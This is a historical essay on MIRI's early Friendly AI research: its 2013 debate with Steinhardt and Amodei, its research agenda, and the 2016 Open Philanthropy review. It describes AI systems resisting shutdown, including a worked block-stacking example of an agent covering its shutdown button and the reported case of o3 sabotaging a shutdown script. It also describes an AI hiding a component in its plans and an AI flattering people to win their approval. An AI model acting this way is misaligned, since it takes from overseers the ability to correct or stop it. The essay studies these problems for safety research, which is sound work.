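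This result comes from a single model in a simple game, so it tells us little about what a much more capable system would conclude. But it is relevant to the hope that an AI would settle its own decision theory. If developers reward copies of a model separately, they may push it towards causal reasoning even if they have never considered Newcomb's problem. The model would then start from causal reasoning when it later judged whether to change.

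## The October 2013 meeting on proofs, statistics and the Löbian obstacle

Most of the earlier arguments took place in writing, but on 27 October 2013 five of the people involved met in person. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser represented MIRI, which had prioritized mathematics since the spring. Karnofsky, who had asked for the meeting, came with Steinhardt, a computer science student at Stanford, and Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there.

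MIRI recorded the conversation and released an edited 62-page transcript the following January. MIRI (2014) also published a summary of the disagreements. Steinhardt wrote the first version, but Yudkowsky thought it expressed several of his views poorly, so Steinhardt kept his own wording and added Yudkowsky's replies. Because MIRI cut and paraphrased the transcript, it is a better guide to the participants' views than to their exact words.

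### Testing and proof

Steinhardt thought that logical methods were unlikely to scale to human-level AI, and that statistics offered a better kind of assurance. A statistical guarantee is a limit on how often a system will fail, calculated from its past behavior. The simplest kind requires only that the trials come from the same source in random order, so nobody has to know what causes failures. If exactly one of 1,001 trials fails, it is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that the first 1,000 succeed and the last one fails is at most 1 in 1,001.

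Yudkowsky accepted this. After 1,000 good results from such a barrel, he said, he would trust the next draw to have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. But he did not think a superintelligent AI would be another draw from the barrel. Engineers might run the power station's controller through 10,000 simulated days and then connect it to the real reactor, where it can rewrite its code and do things that were impossible in the simulation. Each rewrite could introduce a critical fault. Once an AI is superintelligent, it will also face conditions its programmers could not vary beforehand.

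Some guarantees still hold when conditions change. Steinhardt's essay *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* gives the example of someone who bets on horses after seeing how everybody else has bet. Over many races, this person can be sure of doing almost as well as the best of the others, without assuming anything about the horses. One method is to give each of the other bettors a weight, copy them in proportion to their weights, and reduce the weight of anyone who loses. If a bettor can lose between 0 and 1 point in each race, then over 10,000 races this method loses on average at most about 152 points more than the best of 100 bettors, and about 322 more than the best of a billion.

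So statistics need not assume that the future will resemble the past. But the bound limits the total loss over many rounds, each with a limited loss, and only relative to the best bettor available. If a hundred controllers would all melt the reactor in the first heatwave, a system that copies the best of them will melt it too, even though it satisfies the bound.

Yudkowsky's example of a failure was an AI that makes people happy, at first only by making them smile. Its programmers see 10,000 good results. Later it becomes able to produce smiles directly, and it covers the world with smiling faces. Steinhardt called this an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI, and Amodei thought that its model of the world must be very brittle. An AI that could make people smile would need a detailed understanding of why they do it. Yudkowsky replied that the AI understood the difference between smiles and happiness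 perfectly well, and that the programmers had misunderstood the AI because they knew its past behavior but not its goal.

Steinhardt also argued that the world changes all the time, so a system that could not cope with change would fail long before it became powerful. In a 2022 experiment that bears on this argument, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and often ignored the coin. The change of context left the program competent at the game but pursuing something its trainers did not intend, much as Yudkowsky had described. However, the researchers exposed the fault just by testing the program under more varied conditions. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's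 AI Security Institute, now lists such shifts among the reasons why a model that did well in training may act unsafely elsewhere.

Amodei tried to sum up the dispute. Everyone agreed that a general AI would be much harder to predict than a Mars rover, but they disagreed about whether to respond by trying harder to get formal proofs or by moving away from them. Yudkowsky objected to being described simply as a supporter of formal systems. "First-order logic is not a good fit for the environment," he said, meaning the ordinary logic in which mathematicians write systems such as Peano arithmetic. It does fit transistors, which is why engineers prove more and more about computer chips. He wanted to treat the outside world as uncertain and prove theorems about the AI's methods of reasoning, as he had told John Baez in their interview.

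He admitted that even this was a long way off. Revising probabilities exactly takes too much computation, so any theorem that the AI revises them correctly would have to be about an approximation. He thought it was probably also impossible to prove that no rewrite makes the approximation worse. The most he hoped for was a proof that rewriting could be expected to improve the AI's reasoning, without a new, independent chance of error with each rewrite.

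Yudkowsky also wanted proofs about less of the AI than his critics supposed. Amodei asked whether he would put a vision system that had learned from data into a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was basically happy to, as long as it only supplied beliefs. He was more nervous about learned parts that chose actions, especially if those actions included changing the AI's own code.

Muehlhauser, too, described a mixture of proof, testing and spare hardware, like the one engineers use to send a robot to Mars. Steinhardt thought the comparison made things look too easy, because in space "there's not that much stuff."

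Yudkowsky and Steinhardt never agreed on how much testing could achieve. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who could give a 90 per cent guarantee for a superintelligence could surely reach 99.99999 per cent with a little more effort. Steinhardt took this to mean that Yudkowsky wanted a theorem-prover instead of a testing procedure. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't believe testing could reach even 90 per cent.

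### Why MIRI chose the Löbian obstacle

Later in the day, Steinhardt said that one way for researchers to make progress on a distant goal is to find a difficulty that any solution would probably have to overcome. He gave the Löbian obstacle as an example, supposing that this was why Yudkowsky worked on it. Yudkowsky said that it was nothing of the sort. Steinhardt replied that he then didn't know why Yudkowsky cared about it. Yudkowsky said he cared because the problem was "crisp enough that other people can work on".

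At this point Open Philanthropy's copy of the transcript includes a disclaimer by Steinhardt, who explains that his remarks about the obstacle were attempts to understand Yudkowsky's claim and did not reflect his own beliefs. A little later he says he basically agrees with Yudkowsky, but because of the disclaimer this can't count as an endorsement of the Löbian work.

Yudkowsky did not consider the obstacle a big one. He thought it entirely possible that the eventual theory of AI would take an approach in which the obstacle never arose, or that it had a very simple solution nobody had thought of yet. Steinhardt had heard him call it "not a big obstacle" several times, and had always taken him to mean a small obstacle that an AI would still have to get past. Yudkowsky found it puzzling that this was so hard to communicate. He said he had given an example of a possible way around it in the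 tiling agents paper, which Steinhardt admitted he had only skimmed. The abstract of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* presents the difficulty as arising when one builds the formalism in "the most straightforward way", which fits Yudkowsky's account of it as a starting point.

Steinhardt suggested that Yudkowsky might simply be wrong about what mattered for Friendly AI. Yudkowsky answered with several ways of being wrong, from the likeliest to the least likely:

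1. The Löbian obstacle turns out to be irrelevant. He called this probable in the first place.
2. The work that came out of it turns out to say nothing about how an AI can reason about itself. This would be "kind of sad but still plausible".
3. Thinking about machines that modify themselves turns out to be the wrong approach to AI. He thought this substantially less probable, but possible.
4. The intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly make themselves much smarter, turns out to be the wrong thing to worry about. This would make his jaw drop.

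Yudkowsky was treating the obstacle as practice, so people who doubted that real AIs would act on proofs were arguing against something he did not claim. But practice on an artificial problem is worthwhile only if it teaches something about the real one, and he gave little evidence at the meeting that it would. He mainly argued that hardly anything else was ready for outsiders to work on. He could name other things that nobody knew how to do even with unlimited computing power, but he could not state any of them as precisely.

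Amodei thought it would be enough to describe the problems in ordinary English and explain why they mattered, because academics are good at making problems precise. Yudkowsky expected to have to do most of the work himself before anyone else would join in. He guessed that stating the Löbian obstacle had been about half the work of solving it.

Three months later, on 21 January, Muehlhauser told Steinhardt what MIRI had learned from its workshops. According to MIRI's published paraphrase of the conversation (MIRI 2014), people who treated its problems as interesting logic puzzles could work all day on something very close to what the institute cared about and contribute nothing of discernible value to Friendly AI. By far the most progress had come from people who kept asking how an AI would use the result. If so, the case for crisp problems looks weaker, because they may well attract mathematicians,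 but the solutions won't necessarily help.

### Beliefs, values and the meta-utility problem

Steinhardt was much more excited about the problem of the meta-utility function, a rule an AI uses to work out what its utility function should be from what it learns about people. He mentioned a version he had heard from Paul Christiano, in which an AI has unlimited computing power and is meant to acquire a certain utility function but doesn't know what it is. The problem is to design a way for the AI to find out. Yudkowsky suggested another version, in which the AI learns its utility function from the brains of a species without acquiring a reason to rewrite those brains. He worried that this might be too easy, but thought it could be worth writing up.

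Yudkowsky agreed that the meta-utility function mattered, but estimated that it was only about 10 per cent of the work, with the other 90 per cent being to build the rest of the AI so that the function kept working as the machine improved itself. Steinhardt asked why values should be more fragile than beliefs under rewriting if the AI was inferring both from evidence. Yudkowsky answered that "reality bites back" against false beliefs. If a fault leads the controller to believe that water flows uphill, its predictions will fail, and the healthy parts of the system can detect the error. But no prediction fails when a fault changes a tenth of its utility function, and the other nine-tenths give the system no reason to reverse the change.

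This is a good reason to worry about goals, but Yudkowsky had assumed that a rewrite could damage the utility function containing the goals and leave the rest of the AI intact. Steinhardt thought an AI with the right meta-utility function would infer its goals much as it inferred its other beliefs. Anything that spoiled its inference of goals might then spoil other inferences too, and show up in failed predictions.

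Steinhardt thought that people had an ordinary incentive to work on the problem long before AI became superhuman, because they would want machines to do things that are hard to specify by hand. He described programs that watch an expert drive a vehicle and infer what the driver wants. Such a program looks for a penalty per metre for each kind of surface that gives the driver's route the lowest total. If the driver goes 300 metres round on smooth road to avoid 100 metres of gravel, the penalty per metre must be at least three times as high for gravel. Yudkowsky pointed out that somebody had already sorted the surfaces into kinds. He said he would be impressed by a program that formed the concept of slipperiness by itself, or that watched a person play *Super Mario Bros.*, without any prior concept of a video game, and inferred that the player wanted to survive.

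Steinhardt replied that any capable AI would have to form new concepts. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought it would form only concepts that helped it predict things. He used the case of Terri Schiavo, an American woman who spent years in a vegetative state while her family fought in court over whether to keep her alive. He argued that whether she was still a person depends on what people value, and that an AI could predict everything that would happen to her without settling the question. Similarly, an AI that predicts people will learn what makes them approve, which includes every way of fooling them into approving.

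Steinhardt thought an AI would find it useful to distinguish the reasons people agree to things, such as careful thought, an emotional appeal or direct interference with the brain. He expected that what people actually want would be among a thousand such concepts, but conceded that the AI might not see that concept as special.

Much of what Steinhardt expected has happened with language models. They can discuss consent, deception and manipulation in detail, so they evidently have something like the concepts he had in mind. As he predicted, companies also have a commercial incentive to train models on people's judgements, and Amodei helped to develop one of the main methods. Yudkowsky was much too pessimistic when he told Steinhardt he believed nobody would be working on meta-utility in 30 years. But Yudkowsky's point about approval has held up. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its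 model GPT-4o because it flattered users too much.

### The shutdown button

Near the end of the meeting, Yudkowsky gave an example of a concrete open problem, which was to describe an AI that can modify itself but always keeps a working shutdown button. A program can easily copy the code for its button into each new version, but Yudkowsky wanted an agent with goals that has no reason to remove the button or to stop anyone from pressing it.

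Steinhardt suspected existing techniques would solve this. He proposed a machine that reads a 0 or a 1 every thousand instructions or so and must stop when it reads a 1. He believed one could add this feature to any program while slowing it down by at most a factor of two. Yudkowsky found this uninteresting because it was a fact about the computer and not about the mind running on it, which would build itself a new computer without the button as soon as it could.

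Yudkowsky asked Steinhardt to imagine a rational agent with a robot hand that does not put the hand in the way when someone reaches for the button. Steinhardt said that the phrase "rational agent" worried him because it involved many assumptions about what an AI would look like. He called classical decision theory "a bad framework for AI". Yudkowsky asked whether this was because no real machine can maximise expected utility. Steinhardt said that this was one of his reasons, but that it might not be the right time to discuss the others. Yudkowsky replied that his own assumptions were very mainstream, and invited Steinhardt to choose another framework and show an agent within it that leaves the button alone.

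Steinhardt tried a design in which the AI maximizes utility, subject to the rule that it always shuts down when it receives the signal. Yudkowsky's example was an AI whose goal is to stack red blocks as high as possible. It can stack 100 blocks in a day, and there is a one-in-ten chance that its operators will press the button at noon, when it has stacked 50. If it leaves the button alone, it can expect 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95 blocks. If it covers the button with its hand, which takes as long as stacking one block, it will stack 99. Both plans obey Steinhardt's rule, because the signal never arrives in the second. Steinhardt agreed that the AI would block the button, and Yudkowsky told him to solve that problem.

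Yudkowsky acknowledged that one could give shutdown a value in the utility function. But if the value is too small, the AI still tries to keep the operators from pressing the button, and if it is too large, the AI prefers that they press it and may try to make them.

Steinhardt accepted that the problem was important but did not think it was the right one to work on yet. He thought the hard version depended on several other problems, above all how an AI can reason sensibly about itself as part of its surroundings. He would first solve the easy version, then look for a difficulty in the hard one that did not depend on much else. Yudkowsky said he had used much the same method to get from the larger problem of building a Friendly AI to the shutdown problem, though the two disagreed about where the method led. He and colleagues at MIRI later took up the shutdown problem formally in a paper on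 "corrigibility".

Steinhardt never explained his objection to decision theory at the meeting, and his own second design was still a maximiser with a rule attached. His objection reflected a disagreement that had come up earlier with Yudkowsky, who believed that an AI could begin as a "big soup of heuristics" and later turn itself into an agent with something like a utility function. Steinhardt and Amodei both doubted this. If Yudkowsky was right, decision theory is a reasonable way to study the systems that matter, and we can learn little about them from how today's systems are built.

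The problem can arise even in a system that nobody designed to maximise a utility function. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research gave OpenAI's model o3 a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it finished them. In 7 out of 100 runs, o3 interfered with the shutdown script despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Its training may have rewarded it for finishing tasks, so this is only weak evidence that such systems turn into the agents Yudkowsky described, but it is good evidence that the problem he picked was real.

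### Karnofsky's future laboratory

Karnofsky thought the others took too much for granted in talking as though somebody would one day give an AI a utility function, tell it to maximise that function in the world, and switch it on. He expected many opportunities for testing and discovery before then, and believed they would put people in a much better position to solve the philosophical problems. He said the right laboratory was the one "where you're able to poke your AI", not the present one of pure theory. This was a milder form of his 2012 argument, since he was now careful to say that people would have to solve the problems at some point.

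Steinhardt defended Yudkowsky, saying that keeping humans in charge of an AI's learning was not yet a concrete plan because it was not obvious how to do it. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that once he had a concrete proposal he could point out how it would kill people.

Amodei suggested that an AI could print each step of its plan, with the results it expected, for people to approve or reject. It could also keep as little memory as possible between steps, so that it had less room to manipulate anyone. Yudkowsky doubted that wiping its memory would achieve much. He argued that if an AI can design an airliner's wing, forget everything, and still design the rest of the plane to fit the wing, it can also work out again whatever it was doing to manipulate people.

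Yudkowsky also imagined asking an AI for a protein factory to cure malaria. The plans might include a small AI, labelled something like "malaria curing efficiency modulator", with an explanation too long for anybody to follow. Amodei thought people would catch this, because the AI could print its predictions of what would happen with and without the extra component, and these would eventually differ enormously. Yudkowsky replied that someone might by then have forbidden the AI to look more than a year ahead, thinking this was safer. Steinhardt found that a strange objection, but Yudkowsky was worried about the general pattern. He thought that each safeguard dealt with only one danger, that people proposed safeguards that contradicted each other, and that a capable AI would have many other ways of getting what it needed.

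They came closest to agreement on an AI that only answers questions. Yudkowsky said that an AI without goals would take perhaps 50 more years of work than a Friendly AI, because it could not help to design itself. He did not say that it was impossible or unsafe, which was news to Amodei, who had thought that Yudkowsky considered such a system dangerous or incoherent. Steinhardt and Amodei pointed out that programmers already used tools that had no goals. Amodei named compilers, and Steinhardt named programs that help people write and check proofs.

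Amodei then said the linchpin was how hard it would be to see what an AI was thinking. Yudkowsky agreed that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier. Karnofsky thought he was more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about Friendly AI. He believed that the chance of success without better tools was basically zero, and that the problem was too big for Yudkowsky's team and needed a field the size of string theory. Yudkowsky could not picture a world where everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI but nobody had known how to build an unfriendly one five years earlier. According to MIRI's summary, he also doubted that there would still be time to make progress once the tools were good enough.

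Researchers have had something like Karnofsky's laboratory for several years, since they can question language models, retrain them and look inside them. In January 2014 Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that better tools for interpreting AI systems would help with safety, and mentioned autoencoders, networks that learn to compress data and rebuild it. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic, which Amodei co-founded, used a type of autoencoder to pick out millions of recognisable concepts inside one of their models, a result that did not come from pure theory. But nobody can yet read a large model's plans reliably, and companies have not waited until they can, as Yudkowsky worried would happen if the problem was left until later.

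### Whether neural networks had lost

Yudkowsky was pessimistic about transparency because of how he read the history of AI. He said that people first found methods that worked and only then tried to understand them, and that if understanding was hard they used the methods anyway. When he helped Nick Bostrom with a chapter on machine ethics, he had imagined a bank whose neural network turned down black applicants because it had picked up on something correlated with race, and he said that something like this had later happened. Steinhardt thought that getting a method to work and understanding it were more closely linked, since programmers need some understanding of a system to debug it.

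Yudkowsky recalled a time when people liked neural networks *because* nobody understood them, and he thought that time was over. "They're still there but they lost, right?" he asked. "What? No, neural networks are the hottest thing around," Steinhardt answered. Yudkowsky described deep belief networks, a newer kind trained layer by layer, as quite different, but Steinhardt called them new branding for neural networks.

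Steinhardt was right, and there was already good evidence for it. A year earlier, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had won the main annual image-recognition contest. It failed to include the right label in its first five guesses for about 15 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. Steinhardt, by then a professor at Berkeley, later said in Imbue's *Episode 12* that vision tasks were soon "falling like flies". Nearly all the leading AI systems since then have been neural networks.

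This matters for the Löbian work as well as for Yudkowsky's reputation as a forecaster. His plan for Friendly AI combined orderly reasoning about probabilities with a utility function that programmers could read. Neural networks have neither in any obvious form, so proofs about the kind of agent he planned hardly apply to them. But his account of the history was better than his guess about which method would win. People adopted neural networks because they worked, and are still trying to understand them. Moments after the exchange, he mistakenly remarked that people were now happy to have methods with theoretical justifications and transparent internals, and Steinhardt agreed.

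Steinhardt's side of the argument about statistics did not win in quite the way he had hoped, either. One participant in the later dialogue *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma* credits him with a good defence of frequentist algorithms and thinks that frequentists have won an "absolute victory" in machine learning. Neural networks do learn statistically, and engineers judge them mainly by testing, but the tests guarantee little about how a network will behave in untested conditions.

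### After the meeting

Karnofsky had wanted to know whether safety had to be part of an AI's design from the start, how MIRI should involve academics, and whether its research agenda was a good one. As time ran short, he said they had not discussed the third question at all. The exchange about the Löbian obstacle had touched on it, but nobody had tried to compare the agenda with another. The participants also hadn't agreed on whom MIRI should recruit. Steinhardt wasn't sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the problem, and Karnofsky wanted MIRI to spend more time with people who worked on AI.

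Karnofsky met MIRI again on 16 January 2014, this time to discuss the wider strategy for reducing the risk of human extinction, as MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* records. Five days later, Steinhardt and Muehlhauser discussed the research again. Steinhardt said he didn't know how to convince AI researchers that decision theory was relevant, because he didn't think it was likely to be. Muehlhauser thought program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program to meet a formal requirement, might be even more likely to help than decision theory, though he wasn't sure. Steinhardt shared this intuition.

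Steinhardt also said that it was no "slam-dunk" that people needed to prove AI systems safe. But Muehlhauser had a modest kind of proof in mind, modeled on seL4, the core of an operating system, which Gerwin Klein and colleagues had verified mathematically without verifying the software around it. He thought that in a couple of decades engineers might verify the part of an AI that makes its decisions, even if that part was a few orders of magnitude larger than seL4. Since seL4 has roughly 9,000 lines of code, that would mean verifying perhaps a million lines or more.

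Steinhardt saw a use for formal methods, but he wanted more flexible ones that combined logic with probability. He also wanted people to work on translating their intuitive goals for a system into formal requirements. He said researchers were already fairly good at proving that a program meets its requirements, but that writing requirements that match what people want was much harder. Few worked on this because they did not see a good way to begin.

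## How the institute justified the agenda, and how reviewers judged it

MIRI mostly defended its research by answering particular critics. In 2013 and 2014 it also published a general defence, which tried to argue from the value of the far future to a list of technical problems.

### From the far future to Friendly AI

Muehlhauser set out the first part of the justification in MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013). Effective altruism means trying to do as much good as possible with one's money and time. He relied on a dissertation by Nick Beckstead, who argued that our actions matter most for their effect on humanity's course over the coming millions of years and beyond. Muehlhauser thought that superintelligent machines were probably inevitable, and that almost anything people do now would affect the far future only through its effect on those machines. He compared this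 to launching a probe at solar systems that will soon be permanently out of reach, where only the probe's contents will make any difference.

Beckstead suggested a way to lay out the argument, without necessarily endorsing it:

1. To a first approximation, only the future of humanity matters.
2. That future depends far more on how machine intelligence develops than on anything else.
3. So there is a strong presumption in favour of any project that makes it develop better.
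4. Friendly AI research is the most promising way to do that.
5. So there is a strong presumption in favour of Friendly AI research.

Muehlhauser thought the most dubious and least explored part of the argument was the claim that Friendly AI research was the most promising approach. He listed possible alternatives, including strategy research, better technological forecasting and improving science in general. Nearly all the doubts about decision theory and Löb's theorem concern that claim, so someone could accept the rest of the argument and use it to support different work on AI.

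The post also shows that relevance mattered so much because Muehlhauser hoped MIRI would not have to build a Friendly AI itself. The theory would then have to be useful to whoever did build one, and they might choose methods MIRI had not planned for.

### From philosophy to mathematics

MIRI published *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013) eight days after the meeting with Steinhardt and Amodei, to explain how vague worries about AI might turn into something engineers could use. Philosophers had argued for centuries about how people learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that data can sometimes reveal causes without an experiment, and engineers then wrote software that finds them in seconds.

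MIRI thought each part of Friendly AI was somewhere on a path from philosophical idea to mathematics. One example was Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality", the idea that players who reason alike should cooperate because they can expect to make the same choice. MIRI held that work on programs that cooperate when they can prove their opponent will too had turned most of this idea into mathematics. It claimed less for the tiling agents paper, which formalised only a toy version of safe self-modification in order to learn from it.

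*From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* also gives a reason to distrust the process its title describes. Solomonoff induction, the prediction method on which AIXI is built, leaves out parts of the problem of learning from experience, though some very sophisticated thinkers had claimed that it solved the problem. For example, it assumes that the predictor is separate from the world it predicts, whereas a real computer is part of that world. MIRI concluded that people are much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics than at turning mathematics into engineering, and that a mistake in turning philosophy into mathematics could be fatal with a self-improving AI.

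Dai had raised much the same worry when he warned that a formal definition of safety might be wrong. Researchers could test Pearl's mathematics by running the software on data whose causes they already knew, but MIRI had no comparable way to check whether its formulas had left something out.

### Unlimited computing power and the example of chess

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, argued that researchers should understand the ideal solution to a problem before they trust a practical one. Their main example was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine with a man inside. Poe reasoned that a machine could do arithmetic, because each step follows necessarily from the last. He thought that only a mind could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position and nobody can be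 sure of the opponent's reply.

In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a procedure for playing chess perfectly. The machine lists its legal moves, every reply to each, and so on to the end of every possible game, then works backwards from the finished games. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. Shannon estimated about 1,000 possibilities for each pair of moves and 40 pairs in a game, which gives 1,000^40, or 10^120, games. No computer could examine them all, but the procedure defines the best move, and practical programs approximate it by looking a limited number of moves ahead and estimating who is winning at that point.

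MIRI wanted a similar account of intelligence. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, described imagining how to design a safe AI "with a Jupiter-sized computer" and looking for the obstacles that remained. If people could not build one even then, the reason would not be a lack of computing power. In an email that Soares published with his comments, Yudkowsky described three stages: researchers see that a problem is open, solve it assuming unlimited computing power, and much later find a version that works with whatever methods AI developers are using. He thought most of the benefit came from stating problems crisply and from the simple core of a solution, because the complicated parts would not carry over to real AIs.

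The history of chess supports part of this, since Shannon's impractical ideal algorithm did help people design real programs. But practical machines can sometimes be built before the theory exists. Around 1912 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built a machine that could win with a king and rook against a lone king by following fixed rules, without searching through possible games. Shannon also described practical shortcuts in the same paper as his ideal procedure, so programmers never had to work from the ideal alone.

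In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a neural network to play chess at grandmaster level without looking ahead. It learned from positions evaluated by Stockfish, a program that does look ahead, so it still depended indirectly on Shannon's procedure. But that procedure doesn't explain how the network chooses a move or when it will blunder. If advanced AI resembles this network, a theory of ideal reasoning could define good behaviour without helping engineers much to understand their machine.

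Chess also differed from MIRI's problem in that everyone agreed on its rules and on what counted as winning, so it was easy to see that Shannon had found the right ideal. MIRI had to guess the right ideal and had no such rules to check its guess against.

### The agenda of December 2014

Soares and Fallenstein asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals its designers give it, how to make it help them correct its design, and how to specify good goals. Four of the six topics they proposed concerned reliability: decision theory, reasoning about more intelligent successors, uncertainty about logical facts, and how an agent should model a world that contains it.

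The institute's researchers picked topics that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were working on, and that would help safety in particular. They left out program verification, for example, because it already had an active research community. They also left out subjects such as computer vision, which a capable AI would want to improve for its own purposes. But an AI with reasons to deceive its programmers could hardly be trusted to work out how to make AIs easier to correct.

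They argued for decision theory on the grounds that, to choose well, an agent has to work out what would happen if it took each available action. But a program that always does the same thing with the same inputs will take only one of them. Suppose the power station's controller will insert the rods. Asking what would happen if it withdrew them means asking what would follow if a calculation had a different result, like asking what would follow if 123 times 456 were not 56,088. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a false statement of arithmetic, so logic alone gives no useful answer. This argument did not depend on strange games with predictors.

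Soares later said, more generally, that an AI can be seen as searching for an input that makes a function's output large. The input is the AI's next action, and the output is how good the universe will be if it takes that action. A theory of logical uncertainty would help with the search, and decision theory would specify what "if" means, and so which function to search.

This gives a deeper reason for the work than a list of Newcomb-like cases. However, ordinary programs routinely compare hypothetical actions by treating their own choice as something outside the model that they can set freely. That method fails when the model includes the program itself, a copy of it, or somebody who can predict it, so the old doubt about how often an AI would meet such cases remains.

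Soares and Fallenstein feared that AI developers might never have to solve decision theory to build a smarter-than-human system. They thought causal reasoning could be good enough to build one and still lead it to act badly. If so, commercial pressure would not produce a better theory before someone needed it.

The institute justified its work on successors by comparing a military drone with an artificial general. Engineers could use existing methods to verify that a drone follows certain rules, but a general who runs a whole war has to invent strategies that nobody foresaw. Similarly, an AI that builds a smarter successor cannot check everything the successor will do. The institute started with formal logic because people already use it where they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software. It accepted that practical agents would reason mostly with probabilities, but pointed out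 that many of the logical obstacles also appeared in early probabilistic systems.

### Corrigibility and value learning

The newer topics were closer to what critics had asked for. One was corrigibility, meaning that an AI cooperates when people try to correct it, including by shutting it down. The topic followed from the problem Yudkowsky had put to Steinhardt in 2013, and MIRI listed a separate paper on it, *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong.

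Armstrong had proposed a technique called utility indifference, which removes an AI's reason to care whether anyone presses its shutdown button. Take Yudkowsky's block-stacking AI, with its 100 blocks a day and its one-in-ten chance of a press at noon. Its designers now add a rule. If someone presses the button, the AI wants only to shut down, but it also receives credit equal to the score it would have expected without the press. Leaving the button alone is then worth

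0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 100 = 100.

Covering the button still uses up one block, so that plan is worth 99, and the AI leaves the button alone. It also gains nothing by pressing the button itself.

But the AI has no reason to keep the shutdown mechanism useful. Suppose it can build a helper that ignores the button and raises the day's total to 101 blocks. The AI's credit for a press also rises to 101, so building the helper is worth 101 whether or not the operators press the button. If they press it, the AI stops but the helper keeps stacking. Soares and Fallenstein described indifference as a partial solution. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that Armstrong's original proposal had "completely failed to work", but that researchers who knew why would at least avoid the same mistake.

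The calculation does not use formal proofs, so it applies to more kinds of machine than the Löbian obstacle does. But it assumes that designers can write down the AI's utility function and add a term to it. Nobody can edit a language model's goals this way, so the paper's remedy is harder to apply than its description of the problem.

Value learning means getting an AI to learn from examples what people want, much as programs learn to recognise cats. Soares and Fallenstein worried that an AI shown happy people labelled as good might learn only that human-shaped things should look happy, as in Yudkowsky's example of the smiling faces. They suggested that the system should identify features that never varied in its examples and ask about them. In the video game that Langosco and colleagues used, such a system would detect that the coin had always been at the right-hand end and ask whether the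 player wanted it to reach the coin or the end.

The agenda included value learning, which Steinhardt had told Yudkowsky was the more exciting problem, so it addressed part of his complaint. It also explained in fairly plain English why each problem mattered, as Amodei had asked. But four of the six topics still concerned ideal reasoning, and the agenda offered few new reasons to people who doubted that real systems would approximate ideal reasoners.

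The agenda also did little to satisfy people trying to build AGI. A reader of *MIRI's technical research agenda* on Less Wrong argued that safety and capability had to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Soares and Fallenstein briefly addressed the general worry about irrelevance, writing that any work done in advance carries this risk and that the choice was between starting now and trying to produce all the theory at the last minute. But people could also start now on something else, such as experiments with the learning systems that already existed.

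### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy, the grant-making project that had grown out of GiveWell, tried to assess the quality of MIRI's work before deciding on a grant. MIRI chose five recent results, favoring those by newer staff, as Open Philanthropy had requested. All five were about designing reliable agents. Four concerned uncertainty about logical facts, and the fifth concerned systems that reason about themselves.

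The reviewers included seven computer science professors, a graduate student, and four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers: Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The advisers were unusually well informed, but Steinhardt and Amodei had disputed MIRI's approach with Yudkowsky in 2013, and Christiano had worked with MIRI. Their opinions therefore shouldn't count as entirely independent confirmation of the earlier doubts.

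Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress, and that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risk from AI compared with other research it might fund. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative. Its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Most reviewers found the papers technically non-trivial but unimpressive. According to one summary of the advisers' discussion, all the work together was comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision.

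The main exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar that applied a kind of descending trust to a real theorem-proving program. With this method, each further rewrite requires assuming that one more extremely large set exists. The outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) thought only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program.

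The two advisers who reviewed that paper were less hopeful about its usefulness. One rated it "fairly typical" of research proposed on AI safety and thought people probably would not be able to prove strong claims about the AIs they built. The other called it less promising than usual because real agents would mostly rely on rules of thumb, and added that descending trust would be an easier way around the problem if it did arise.

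A reviewer of another paper found gaps in a proof behind its main result and could not confirm that the result was valid. Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor, one of the paper's authors, published clarifications. Dai had predicted errors of this kind, though outside readers found the problem before anybody had relied on the theorem.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, about a quarter of its annual budget, and decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years. Most of its reasons for making a grant did not depend on the papers. MIRI had drawn attention to the problem of giving AI the right goals when few others did, and a grant would bring more researchers and more varied ideas into a small field. Open Philanthropy admitted that hardly anybody was clearly qualified to judge the research.

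### MIRI's answers to the reviewers

MIRI (2016) announced the grant and acknowledged that the reviews were "generally negative". Soares thought most of the criticism was reasonable. He agreed that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and said that nobody at MIRI wanted to build an AI out of theorem provers. He considered logic the best tool available for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7". On rules of thumb, he replied that they approximate something, and that if the thing they approximate would not work, they probably would not either.

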